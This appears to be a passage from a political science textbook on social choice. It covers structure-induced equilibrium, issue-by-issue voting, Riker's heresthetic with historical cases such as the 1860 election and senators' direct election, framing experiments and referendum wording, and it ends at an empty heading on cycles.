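Some evidence suggests that procedural positions give individual legislators power beyond their votes. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. Donors would have little reason to give chairs more if the position added no influence beyond the chair's own vote. But a chair can both draft bills and block them, so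 the donations do not show whether donors value the power to propose or the power to block.

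## Structure-induced equilibrium

Most laws stay in force long after they pass, which is puzzling if almost every policy would lose a vote to some alternative. Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in his 1981 article "Why so much stability?". LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) quotes his observation that "acts are passed with reasonable dispatch and then remain unchanged". Tullock looked for the answer in vote trading, where members support each other's projects.

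Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied the same year that vote trading cannot explain stability, because nothing enforces the trades. In the budget committee with ideal points at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), the second and third members could agree on (2,2), an extra 2 million each for schools and roads. But the first member could then offer the second (2,0), which both of them prefer, and the deal would collapse. Shepsle and Weingast argued that legislatures are stable because their institutions limit which policies members can compare. A structure-induced equilibrium is a policy that survives, even though majorities prefer other policies to it, because the rules keep all of those policies from reaching a vote.

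Stability alone is not evidence that institutions cause it. Grofman and Uhlaner, in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, note that cyclical majorities almost never appear in practice. If majority preferences seldom form a cycle, as surveys of voters suggest, institutions account for little of the stability. Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability?*, later distinguished preference cycles from voting cycles. Majority preferences may form a cycle without the group ever adopting the policies in turn, and only in such cases can institutions be the reason that decisions last.

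### Committees, jurisdictions and amendments

The theory goes back to Shepsle's 1979 article *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, which added three features of real organisations to the spatial model. A committee system divides the work among groups of members, a jurisdictional arrangement gives each committee its own issues, and an amendment control rule limits how the full legislature may change a committee's proposals.

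In a simple version, each committee handles one issue, and only that committee can bring a bill on it to the floor, where the full legislature votes. Amendments must be germane, that is, on the same issue as the bill. A policy is then stable if, on every issue, either no majority on the floor wants a change or the committee prefers the status quo to whatever the floor would pass if the committee sent it a bill.

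Suppose the three members of the budget committee now stand for three equal blocs in a larger council, and the third bloc controls the roads committee. That bloc wants an extra 4 million for roads, while the other two want no change. Under an open rule, the full council can amend a roads bill to any level of spending, but under a closed rule it must accept or reject the bill as it stands.

| Roads policy now in force | Result under an open rule | Result under a closed rule |
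|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | Almost 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

When policy is at −2, a closed rule lets the committee exploit the bad fallback, as the school superintendent did in the previous section. When policy is at 1, the committee wants more and the floor wants less, so nothing passes. When policy is at 5, the committee and the floor both prefer 4, but under an open rule the committee will not introduce a bill because the floor would amend it to 0. In this case a majority of the council does better by giving up its right to amend.

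### One issue at a time

Even without committees that can block bills, a group can reach a stable outcome if each proposal may change only one issue. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, think such procedures are common in informal meetings and in legislatures that require germane amendments.

The argument for stability rests on Black's theorem. Preferences are separable if what a member wants on one issue does not depend on what the group decides on the others. If they are also single-peaked on each issue, each issue has a median that no other position on that issue can beat. The combination of these medians is stable, and the group reaches it after one decision per issue, in any order.

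The budget committee's median is 0 on both budgets. Starting from (1,1), the first and third members vote to cut schools to 0, and the first and second vote to cut roads to 0. The committee ends at (0,0), although the second and third members prefer (1,1). They cannot propose a return to (1,1), because that would change both budgets at once. If they proposed the two increases separately, both would fail.

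This procedure finds the core when one exists, because every median line, including the one for each issue, passes through the core. Feld and Grofman point out that when there is no core, members are unlikely to notice that a majority would prefer another policy, because any such policy differs from the chosen one on several issues at once.

### Redefining the issues

The committee could instead vote on the sum of the two budget changes and on their difference, schools minus roads. The members' Euclidean preferences are separable on these issues too, because the two directions are perpendicular. The members' ideal sums are 0, 4 and 4, with a median of 4, and their ideal differences are 0, 4 and −4, with a median of 0. Together these medians give (2,2).

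The same three people with the same preferences therefore leave both budgets unchanged under one division of the question and raise each by 2 million under the other. Whoever divides the question into issues can change the outcome without altering anyone's preferences or excluding any policy.

Feld and Grofman illustrate the choice of which questions to decide with a university department that is hiring. The department could first decide on seniority and then choose between a theorist and an empirical researcher. Or it could decide on political orientation and on whether the new colleague should work on big questions or applied problems. They suspect that people in faculty meetings sometimes haggle over procedure because they are half aware of what is at stake.

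The person who divides the question has much less freedom than McKelvey's agenda setter. Feld and Grofman prove that with *m* perpendicular issues, the result lies within √*m* yolk radii of the yolk's centre. With two issues, the result is where two perpendicular median lines cross. Each line passes within the yolk's radius, *r*, of the centre, so they cross at most √2 *r* from it, the diagonal of a square with sides of length *r*.

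For the budget committee, this limit is about 1.66. The point (0,0) is exactly that far from the centre, because both axes touch the yolk. The possible results form a petal-shaped outline with tips at (0,0) and (2,2). The status quo of (1,1) is inside the petal, so no perpendicular division produces it. In larger groups the yolk is usually smaller. Feld and Grofman think members may often do better to tolerate a division they dislike than to fight it.

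### When the issues are linked

A committee is more likely to vote on the total and the school budget than on the total and the difference between the school and road budgets. But preferences over the total and the school budget are not separable. If the total is fixed, every extra million for schools is a million less for roads, so a member's view of the total depends on how the money will be divided.

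The order of the votes then matters, even if all members look ahead correctly. If the committee sets the total first, members foresee that the median member will then favour an equal split. The second and third members therefore vote for a total of 4, and the result is (2,2). If the committee decides on schools first, it chooses 0 for schools and then a total of 0.

Members also need to forecast later votes. The second member wants a total of 4 if the money will be split equally, but no increase if all of it will go to roads. *Voting One Issue at a Time* (1983) shows that, for risk-averse voters who maximise expected utility, an uncertain forecast can be replaced with its average. Such links between issues are hard to avoid in budgeting because, according to *A Correction in Elementary Public Choice Geometry*, a shared budget makes publicly provided goods substitutes even if people's underlying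 tastes are separable. This makes issue-by-issue voting less effective than the usual diagrams suggest.

Stability does not require separability, however. For each level of one issue, we can find the median of members' preferred levels on the other. If preferences are continuous and strictly convex and each issue has an upper and a lower limit, these medians change continuously. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one combination where every issue is at its median, given the rest. Gerald Kramer analysed issue-by-issue voting in 1972, and de Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces*, call this combination a Kramer–Shepsle equilibrium. They contrast it with the outcome of voting on the issues in a fixed sequence. With the total and the school budget as the issues, the equilibrium is (0,0), whereas setting the total first leads to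 (2,2).

### Who chooses the rules?

Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, objected that instability can pass from the choice of policies to the choice of rules. He called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". If members know which policies each set of rules will produce, a vote on the rules is in effect a vote on policy.

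The budget committee shows how. Suppose it must choose by majority vote among three ways of dividing the question, each with two perpendicular issues.

| Issues put to separate votes | Medians | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Schools + roads; schools − roads | 4 and 0 | (2, 2) |
| 2 × schools + roads; schools − 2 × roads | 4 and 0 | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Schools + 7 × roads; 7 × schools − roads | 4 and 0 | (0.08, 0.56) |

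The first and second members prefer (1.6, 0.8) to (2, 2). The first and third prefer (0.08, 0.56) to (1.6, 0.8). The second and third prefer (2, 2) to (0.08, 0.56), so the committee's preferences over the three procedures form a cycle. These issues are artificial, but Feld and Grofman report that with three voters the possible results are always cyclical when there is no core, and they conjecture that this holds for any number of voters.

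Losers have other ways to upset an equilibrium. Fiorina and Shepsle list adding or removing options, changing the rules, moving the decision to another body and, in the extreme case, leaving the group.

One reply to Riker is that changing the rules often takes more than a simple majority. Cox and McCubbins (1993), in *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, explain that members of the American House can change its standing rules only by unanimous consent, by a two-thirds vote to suspend them, or after a report from the Rules Committee. But the Constitution lets the House make its own rules, so a determined majority could override these restrictions.

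Cox and McCubbins set out three other replies. In one of them, Shepsle (1986) argues that nobody can be sure which policies new rules would produce. Members know roughly what to expect from the present rules, so cautious members may keep them even if they hope for something better.

A second possibility is that building a new majority takes time and effort. If the core is only just empty, the gain from any change may be too small to justify the effort. However, Cox and McCubbins report the common complaint that this can explain anything unless someone measures the effort independently, since one can always say that it was high where policy lasted and low where it changed. Feld and Grofman, in *Stability induced by no quibbling*, consider instead a social norm against quibbling, which could have a similar effect without any formal rule.

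Cox and McCubbins favour the third reply, that party membership works like a bond that members forfeit if they defect. A long-standing party rule required House Democrats to support the party's choices for Speaker, committee chairs and committee members. An expelled member would lose committee seats and seniority, and might lose the party's nomination at the next election. A new majority could not fully compensate defectors for these losses, because it cannot legislate away the value that voters attach to a party label. The evidence is weaker for the House's standing rules, since the party had no equally explicit requirement to support them. Cox and McCubbins infer one partly from how consistently the majority party votes together when the House adopts its rules.

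King (1994) notes that each new Congress generally adopts the previous one's House rules with minor changes. But he warns against inferring that committee jurisdictions are fixed, because the written rules are only one source of a committee's claim to an issue. Protection from amendments can also vary from bill to bill. *Committee Power and Amendment Rights in the U.S. House* (2004) emphasises decisions that the Rules Committee makes after a bill has gone to committee, which affect how many challenges the bill faces on the floor. Part of the structure that is supposed to keep policy stable therefore depends on frequent decisions.

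### How much power do committees have?

Riker's objection would apply even if Shepsle's model described legislatures perfectly, which other critics doubt. In 1992 Douglas Dion published counterexamples in which the equilibrium disappears under weaker assumptions. The equilibrium depends on narrow jurisdictions. If a single bill from the budget committee may cover both schools and roads and the floor may amend it freely, the germaneness rule excludes nothing, and every policy again loses to another.

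Keith Krehbiel questioned whether committees can defy a majority of the House. A majority can sign a petition to take a bill away from a committee, and the House can suspend its rules or attach the contents of a blocked bill to another one. If these routes are easy to use, a committee can block only what the majority is willing to have blocked. Krehbiel also used interest-group ratings to compare committee members with the whole House, and in 1990 he reported little evidence that most committees were unrepresentative. The roads committee in the example above has noticeable power only because its members want something different from the rest of the council.

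Krehbiel and Thomas Gilligan proposed that legislatures have committees mainly because they need information. In their model, a committee can spend resources studying a bill's likely effects before proposing it. Under an open rule, the floor can infer some of what the committee has learned and then amend the bill to suit itself, so the committee may not find the study worthwhile. A closed rule gives the committee a larger share of the benefit. The floor may accept a somewhat less attractive policy in return for knowing more about its consequences.

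This theory offers an answer to Riker, since a majority has no reason to abolish rules that serve it. But Gilligan and Krehbiel placed policies on a line, where a core exists anyway, so their model does not explain how a legislature avoids cycles in more dimensions. In *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, Weingast and Marshall (1988) argue instead that committees enforce bargains among members who care about different issues. A member from a farming district can give up influence over urban policy in exchange for influence over agriculture, and control of the relevant committee makes it harder for later majorities to break the deal. On this view, committees should differ from the floor, so Krehbiel's comparison counts against it.

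### An experiment with two chambers

Comparisons of real legislatures cannot easily show whether institutions cause stability, because countries with different institutions also differ in other ways and nobody can observe legislators' preferences directly. *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* (Bottom, Eavey and colleagues, 2000) therefore uses an experiment in which 40 committees of six students each chose a point on a plane. Students earned more money the closer the chosen point was to their own ideal point. The ideal points were the same in every committee, and only the voting rule changed.

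In ten committees, any four members could change policy. The other 30 committees had two chambers of three members each, and a change needed two votes in each chamber. Six people can form 15 groups of four, but only nine of these include two members of each chamber. The other six groups are majorities of the whole committee but cannot change policy. Whether excluding them creates a core depends on who sits in which chamber.

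| Voting rule | Core | Standard deviation of outcomes, horizontal | Average number of successful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1, 3, 6 and members 2, 4, 5 | Yes | 17 | 2.1 |
| Members 1, 4, 6 and members 2, 3, 5 | Yes | 13 | 2.2 |
| Members 1, 3, 5 and members 2, 4, 6 | No | 29 | 2.6 |
| One chamber | No | 40 | 3.3 |

When the rule created a core, outcomes were much less scattered horizontally, the direction that separates the two cores. Vertically, single-chamber outcomes were only slightly more scattered than those with a core. Of the 20 committees with a core, 15 ended in the region where the theory predicted the winning coalition would take them. Two chambers without a core were not reliably more stable than a single chamber, so having two chambers did little by itself. One committee with two chambers and no core passed six proposals in a row and went through the same cycle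 of coalitions twice.

The voting rule also determined who gained. When members 4 and 5 sat in the same chamber and could together veto any change, they earned an average of $10.81 and $8.95. When the core favoured members 2 and 3, who now shared a chamber, members 4 and 5 earned $1.42 and $1.91. Members therefore have strong reasons to fight over the rules, as Riker supposes in his objection, but in the experiment they could not change them.

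Fairness had less influence here than in Sauermann's experiments. Members did not know how much others would earn and could not discuss amounts, and Bottom and colleagues had chosen the payoffs so that no outcome would satisfy everyone. Even so, in one committee the two weakest members persuaded a stronger one to reverse his vote, and earned about $3.75 each. All six members debated together, unlike in a real two-chamber legislature, so the experiment isolates the effect of the voting rule. With only ten committees for each rule, the estimates of scatter are imprecise.

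### What roll calls can show

Recorded votes in Congress suggest that choices may also be stable because conflict has few dimensions. Bottom and colleagues cite work by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that an economic dimension and a secondary social one account for a very high proportion of votes through almost all of American history. More recently, *Legislators’ roll-call voting behavior increasingly corresponds to intervals in the political spectrum* describes Senate voting in terms of a single left–right line. If members' preferences really fit a line, Black's theorem is enough to explain stability without committees and jurisdictions.

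But members can vote along a line without having preferences that fit one. The same study places every Republican in the 2017 to 2019 Senate except Susan Collins in an identical position, and suggests that party guidelines may have overridden most of their individual views. Roll calls also cover only the proposals that reached a vote. If a committee or a party leader blocks a bill because it would split the majority party, that split never appears in the record. A legislature whose rules suppress a second dimension of conflict can therefore produce the same voting record as one whose members disagree along only one.

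## Heresthetic and framing

Procedure can protect a policy for decades, but the losers can still try to change what the vote is about. William Riker called this heresthetic, a word he coined from the Greek for choosing. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he described it as structuring the world so that one can win. The book's twelve stories include the flying club and the Powell amendment. Rhetoric works by persuasion, but in heresthetic, Riker (1991) wrote, "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all".

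The three forms of heresthetic are agenda control, strategic voting (which includes vote trading), and manipulation of the issues themselves. Politicians manipulate issues by raising one that splits the opposing majority or suppressing one that splits their own side.

Manipulating the issues matters most to the argument about instability. Mackie notes in *Democracy Defended* (2003), his book-length reply to Riker, that Riker accepted that uncontrived cycles are "quite rare" (chapter *Strategic voting and agenda control*). Surveys and ranked ballots also suggest that they are rare. Cycles can therefore explain much of politics only if politicians are able to create them.

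### How a second issue splits a majority

Suppose a town council has three equal blocs. Two want a local tax of 2% and the third wants 8%. If the tax rate is the only issue, 2% is the median and beats every other rate, so the high-tax bloc always loses.

But the two low-tax blocs disagree about Sunday shopping. The secular bloc wants shops to open for 8 hours and the religious bloc wants 2, and they have left the limit at 5 hours to avoid a quarrel. The high-tax bloc also wants 8 hours. The table shows how far three policies are from each bloc's ideal point, assuming everyone gives one hour the same weight as one percentage point of tax.

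| Policy | Secular, low-tax (2%, 8 hours) | Religious, low-tax (2%, 2 hours) | High-tax (8%, 8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5 hours (status quo) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.71 |
| 4%, 8 hours | 2.00 | 6.32 | 4.00 |
| 6%, 5 hours | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.61 |

The high-tax bloc can now propose a 4% tax together with 8 hours of Sunday opening. The secular low-tax bloc accepts because it cares more about the three extra hours than about the two extra points of tax. The tax rate rises from 2% to 4%, even though nobody has changed their mind about taxes.

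This victory may not last. The religious and high-tax blocs both prefer 6% and 5 hours to the new policy. The two low-tax blocs both prefer the status quo to 6% and 5 hours, so the three policies form a cycle. The religious bloc could also win back its former partner by offering 2% and 7 hours. Raising a new issue breaks up the old majority but does not guarantee that whoever raised it will get the policy they want.

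The manoeuvre also works only if the issue matters enough to the people it is meant to attract. If the secular low-tax bloc gave an hour less than two-thirds the weight of a percentage point, it would reject the 4% package. The two low-tax blocs must disagree on the issue. If the council had a rule against reopening the Sunday question, the tax would stay at 2%.

### Slavery and the election of 1860

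Riker's most ambitious example covers forty years of American history. In Mackie's summary in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, the main conflict before the Civil War was economic, between an agrarian Democratic coalition and a commercial Whig one. Both parties had northern and southern wings. Democratic leaders kept slavery off the national agenda with the Missouri Compromise of 1820, and northern Whigs, on the weaker side, looked for an issue that would split the Democrats. Riker saw their first attempt in the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, and their final success in Abraham Lincoln's election. David Wilmot was a Democrat, however, which fits this account poorly.

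On 27 August 1858, in Freeport, Illinois, the Republican Abraham Lincoln asked Stephen Douglas, the Democratic senator he was challenging, whether a territory's people could lawfully exclude slavery before it became a state. The Supreme Court had ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Lincoln Bested Douglas in Their Famous Debates* reproduces the wording of Lincoln's question.

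Either answer would cost Douglas support. Many Illinois voters wanted settlers to be able to keep slavery out, so a "no" could lose him his seat. Southern Democrats wanted protection for slavery in every territory, so a "yes" would damage his chances of leading a united party in 1860. Douglas said yes, explaining that settlers could refuse to pass the local laws slavery depended on. According to Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858*, Lincoln's friends had objected to the questions beforehand, and later writers took his reply to them as a sign that he was willing to lose in 1858 to win in 1860.

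Douglas kept his seat, but the Democrats split in 1860. *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?* (Tabarrok and Spector 1999) describes how his supporters won the fight over the party platform by 165 votes to 138 but could not get him the two-thirds he needed for the nomination. After 57 ballots the convention adjourned. When it met again six weeks later, most of the pro-slavery delegates walked out and nominated John Breckinridge. John Bell ran for a fourth party that avoided the slavery question. Lincoln won with 39.8% of the popular vote and 180 of the 303 electoral votes, while Douglas won 29.4% of the popular vote but only 12 electoral votes.

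Riker estimated how each candidate's supporters ranked the other three. The table shows the support for each candidate in three head-to-head contests, based on his estimates as Tabarrok and Spector print them. All figures are percentages of the whole electorate.

| Supporters of | Share of voters | Prefer Lincoln to Bell | Prefer Bell to Douglas | Prefer Douglas to Lincoln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
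| Lincoln | 39.8 | 39.8 | 30.2 | 0 |
| Douglas | 29.4 | 12.2 | 0 | 29.4 |
| Breckinridge | 18.2 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| Bell | 12.6 | 0 | 12.6 | 6.2 |
| All voters | 100 | 54 | 52 | 54 |

On these figures Lincoln beats Bell, Bell beats Douglas and Douglas beats Lincoln. Breckinridge loses to all three.

The cycle depends on Riker's guess that about three-quarters of Lincoln's voters ranked Bell second and the rest ranked Douglas second. If just over 4% of Lincoln's voters switched their second choice from Bell to Douglas, Douglas would beat Bell and become the Condorcet winner.

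Tabarrok and Spector wrote to 100 historians of the period and received 13 complete sets of estimates. On average, the historians put Douglas second for 53% of Lincoln's voters. Their average figures produce no cycle, and Douglas beats both Lincoln and Bell by about 58 to 42. Mackie, in *Antebellum politics concluded*, also finds that Douglas wins the head-to-head comparisons and elections under four other voting rules. He attributes Lincoln's victory to the electoral college and to a plurality rule that ignored many voters' preference for Douglas over Lincoln.

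The historians also estimated voters' preferences without opinion polls or ranked ballots. They had read much of the same scholarship, and their average can hide individual estimates that imply a cycle. Counties where one of the four candidates had no ballots might provide better evidence. These existed because parties printed their own ballots and none covered every state. If Republicans in such places had moved to Bell or Douglas in a nearby election, that would be some evidence of their second choices. But Lincoln's supporters matter most here, and this method would provide the least evidence about them because most lived where he was on the ballot.

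Riker claims that Lincoln won by splitting the Democrats, but the split alone cannot account for the result. House Divided gives the traditional view that it virtually assured a Republican victory. Tabarrok and Spector, however, report that Lincoln would have kept his electoral college majority even if every vote against him had gone to a single opponent, because his support was concentrated in the populous free states. A united Democratic party might still have campaigned better and won over some of his voters.

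It is also unclear whether Lincoln's question at Freeport caused the Democratic split. Douglas replied that he had given the same answer many times, and southern Democrats had already turned against him because he opposed a pro-slavery constitution for Kansas. The question may have sharpened an existing division.

Lincoln's opponents also tried heresthetic. According to Breckinridge's biographer, Jefferson Davis persuaded Breckinridge to accept the nomination so that Breckinridge could offer to withdraw together with Douglas and Bell in favour of a compromise candidate. Douglas refused, and Breckinridge felt honour-bound to stay in the race. Tabarrok and Spector calculate that without Breckinridge, Lincoln and Douglas would have been almost level in the popular vote.

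### Depew and the election of senators

Under the Constitution, state legislatures chose United States senators until 1913. In 1902, when the Senate was considering an amendment to let voters elect them, Chauncey Depew of New York proposed adding federal protection for voting rights. Southern states had by then excluded most Black citizens from voting, and southern Democrats who favoured direct election would not accept it with federal supervision attached. Riker argued that Depew, who opposed direct election, had deliberately created a cycle that blocked the reform for nine years.

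If there were three groups of senators, none of them a majority, a cycle of this kind would require the following rankings.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who favoured direct election | Direct election with the rider | Direct election without it | Status quo |
| Southern Democrats | Direct election without the rider | Status quo | Direct election with it |
| Republicans who opposed direct election | Status quo | Direct election with the rider | Direct election without it |

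With these rankings, Depew's rider would be a killer amendment, as Riker believed Powell's was. However, Depew's case has a better record of what senators wanted, though it dates from 1911.

By then the dispute over voting rights had changed sides. The National Archives' *House Joint Resolution 39, May 1, 1911*, describes a "race rider" in the House's version, a clause that would have given state legislatures complete control of Senate elections and so prevented federal action against racial discrimination. Early in 1911 the Senate removed a similar clause from its own proposal, then voted 54 to 33 for direct election, four votes short of the required two-thirds. A majority therefore preferred direct election under federal supervision to the status quo, whereas in a majority cycle like the one in the table, the status quo would have won.

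The vote also shows that a rider can defeat a constitutional amendment without any majority cycle. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote, so its opponents need only a little more than a third of senators to block it. Depew could have done so even if most senators preferred direct election, with or without his rider, to the existing system.

In Mackie's account, the amendment failed early in 1911 because neither version had enough votes, and passed later that year because new senators supported it. Senator Joseph Bristow of Kansas proposed a substitute without the race rider. The National Archives' *Substitute Amendment to House Joint Resolution 39, May 15, 1911* records that the Senate adopted the substitute on a close vote. The Senate then passed the amendment by 64 to 24. Bristow's version beat both the House's version and the status quo, so it was the Condorcet winner among the three if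 senators voted sincerely.

Mackie concludes that there was no cycle in 1902 either, and counts 11 errors of fact and interpretation in Riker's account. The inference from 1911 to 1902 is weaker than the evidence for 1911, because many senators had changed in between. A count of senators' intentions made in 1902, like the whips' count that survives for Powell's amendment, would be stronger evidence. So would letters showing whether reformers preferred the version with Depew's rider or would have dropped the rider to save the bill.

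### The same options in different words

A framing effect is a change in people's expressed preferences caused by how someone describes the options or which considerations the description stresses. Framing requires no new issue or option. An agenda setter changes which options are voted on against each other, a politician who raises a new issue changes what divides the voters, and someone who frames a choice changes how voters judge the existing options.

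The clearest cases of framing use logically equivalent descriptions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

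| Description | Chose the certain result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| People saved | 72% | 28% |
| People who die | 22% | 78% |

A committee deciding by majority rule would probably have chosen a different programme in each group. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the choices differed because people tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses.

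The effect has held up well, though it now looks smaller. In 2014, as part of the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants across 36 samples and found the same pattern at about half the original size.

Psychologists disagree about whether readers take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better than its counterpart in the other version. In his experiments the framing effect disappeared when the wording included "exactly". In 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported that the effect remained after such clarifications.

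Even a small framing effect can matter when majorities are narrow. In the four-option profile from the first section, voter 2 ranks d just above a. If a different description of d led this voter to rank a above d, a would beat every other option and the cycle would disappear. A description with the opposite effect could create a cycle.

### Stressing one consideration

Political frames usually stress different facts or values, so they are not equivalent. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When the question first mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, compared with 45% when it first mentioned the risk of violence. The two groups judged the same rally with different reasons for or against it in mind.

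Single words can have a similar effect. Kenneth Rasinski (1989) found in American surveys on public spending that about 20% of people thought the country spent too little on "welfare", while about 65% thought it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". The two phrases overlap in meaning but are not synonyms, and "welfare" may remind people of particular programmes they dislike.

Stressing a consideration can also add an issue. Suppose the secular low-tax bloc in the town council at first gives an hour of Sunday shopping half the weight of a percentage point of tax, and so rejects the package of 4% and 8 hours. If a campaign about personal freedom makes an hour count as much as a percentage point, the bloc will accept the package, although its ideal point has not moved. The Policy & Politics paper *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* describes this as heresthetic,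 because reframing an unpopular policy can draw on attitudes that voters already hold. Riker's line between persuasion and heresthetic is hard to draw in such cases, since the campaign has to persuade people that the second issue matters.

### Competition and discussion

In most framing experiments each person sees only one description, but in a political campaign the other side usually replies. James Druckman tested whether this difference matters in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), using the disease problem and similar choices. Some participants also saw the opposite description, and others discussed the problem in groups whose members had read different versions. Both treatments greatly reduced framing effects and often eliminated them. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced them much less.

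Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found a similar pattern in 2003 with frames that stressed different considerations. Their participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform either as a threat to free speech or as a check on special interests. The frame influenced people who did not discuss the article and those who talked only with others who read the same version. It had no lasting influence on people in groups that included readers of both versions.

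But competition does not always remove the effect. Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007) varied the number and strength of the arguments people received about limits on urban growth and about a rally by an extremist group, after asking other participants which arguments were persuasive. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, but a strong argument beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one twice. When Chong and Druckman (2010) separated the opposing messages by days or weeks, most people gave more weight to the latest one.

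Timing matters for framing as it does for agendas, but for a different reason. A later argument has an advantage because people have forgotten the earlier one. A committee that hears both sides just before voting is better protected against this effect than an electorate that hears one side in March and the other in October.

### Wording a referendum

Every voter in a referendum reads the same ballot question, whatever campaign arguments they hear. In 1997 opponents of affirmative action in Houston wanted a question modelled on California's Proposition 209, which had banned discrimination and preferential treatment and had won about 55% of the vote a year earlier. The city council instead asked whether to end affirmative action for women and minorities in city employment and contracts. About 55% voted no. The contrast suggests that the wording mattered, but Houston and California had different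 electorates and campaigns, so the two results cannot show how much of the difference came from the wording.

In a survey experiment, *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (2015), Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan gave respondents different descriptions of the same ballot measures. The wording changed how many people supported a measure, but had much less effect on respondents who also received the kind of information a campaign provides. Wording should therefore matter most for obscure measures at the bottom of a long ballot. Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey (2011) found that more voters skip a question when its language is harder to read.

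Britain's independent Electoral Commission tests proposed referendum questions on members of the public. Before Scotland's referendum in 2014, the Scottish government suggested asking "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The commission concluded that "Do you agree" might encourage people to say yes, and the government dropped those words. For the 2016 referendum on the European Union, the commission objected to a question that mentioned only remaining a member. The final ballot mentioned both remaining and leaving, and replaced "yes" and "no" with "remain" and "leave".

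These tests check for bias and confusion, so they do not measure how many votes the original wording would have changed. The 2016 result was 52% to 48%, close enough for a shift of two points to reverse it. But people had heard months of argument by then, and experiments suggest that the question's wording would have affected them less than it would have affected voters who knew little about the subject.

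### When is framing manipulation?

Framing is easiest to condemn when it only replaces one description with an equivalent one. "400 of the 600 people will die" gives the same information as "200 of the 600 will be saved", so a speaker who changes someone's choice by switching between them has influenced it without giving a reason. Critics of framing add that stressing one side of a question exploits the same weakness, because people have limited attention and tend to judge by whatever comes to mind. For example, a speaker who mentions only free speech may be telling the truth and still be counting on listeners to forget about violence.

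Others see stressing a consideration as an ordinary part of argument. A voter who is prompted to think about the risk of violence for the first time gains a relevant reason to oppose the rally, and may be right to change position. Politicians have to describe policies, and no description covers everything that matters. On this view, the remedy for a one-sided frame is a good reply from the other side.

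One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would stick to their choice after seeing the alternative description. Many choices in Druckman's experiments fail this test, which suggests that the wording produced them. But a choice that passes may still rest on an unsound argument. Chong and Druckman measured an argument's strength by how persuasive people found it, and a misleading appeal to fear can persuade people even after they hear a reply.

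Judging framing by the speaker's motives leads to odd results in Riker's own cases. Depew may have raised voting rights only to block another reform, but Black citizens in the South were being kept from the polls. Lincoln stood to gain from a quarrel among Democrats about slavery, but slavery was also the most important moral question in American politics. If party leaders had kept slavery off the agenda to hold their coalition together, as Riker believed, their silence was as manipulative as Lincoln's question.

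## What instability means for democracy

If a politician can change the result of a vote while everyone's preferences stay the same, it is hard to call that result the will of the people. William Riker developed this idea into a general argument about democracy in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), which Mackie says "approached the status of orthodoxy" in political science.

Riker used "populism" for a theory of voting. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes its two propositions: what the people want as a body ought to be policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law. Under the "liberalism" that Riker preferred, elections need only allow citizens to remove officials, which gives the public "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

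### Riker's argument

Several voting rules are fair, and they can pick different winners from the same preferences. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule of the kind he studied has some serious defect, so settling on one rule does not help. If majority preferences form a cycle, something else must decide the outcome, such as the order of the votes. Leaders can exploit this by controlling the agenda or raising a new issue, and voters can do so by voting insincerely.

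Someone who sees only the final result usually cannot tell whether a majority cycle or agenda control affected it. Many outcomes may reflect what most people want, but nobody knows which ones, so no outcome has the authority that populists claim for it. Riker can therefore concede that cycles rarely arise without manipulation and still conclude that populism fails, "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

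Riker opposed a proposal for a national system of grand juries that would instruct members of Congress, and he worried that technology would one day let citizens replace the legislature by voting on statutes at the push of a button.

### Different rules, different winners

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. In the four-option profile, b gets six points, a gets five, d gets four and c gets three. So b wins, although a majority prefers a to b. A different fair rule could elect a, so whoever picks the rule may in effect pick the winner.

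Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that this does not make the outcome arbitrary. *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn 2015) summarises their reply as saying that institutions can greatly reduce the range of possible outcomes. The Borda count and most tournament solutions reject c, which every voter ranks below b. In a policy space, many procedures produce outcomes near the centre. An outcome can therefore depend on the rule and also, to a large extent, on what voters want.

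This is a sound answer to the charge that voting is meaningless. It is less help to populists, because they have to claim that the people wanted *a* in particular, when a fair rule might have produced *b* or *d*.

### Cycles that nobody sees

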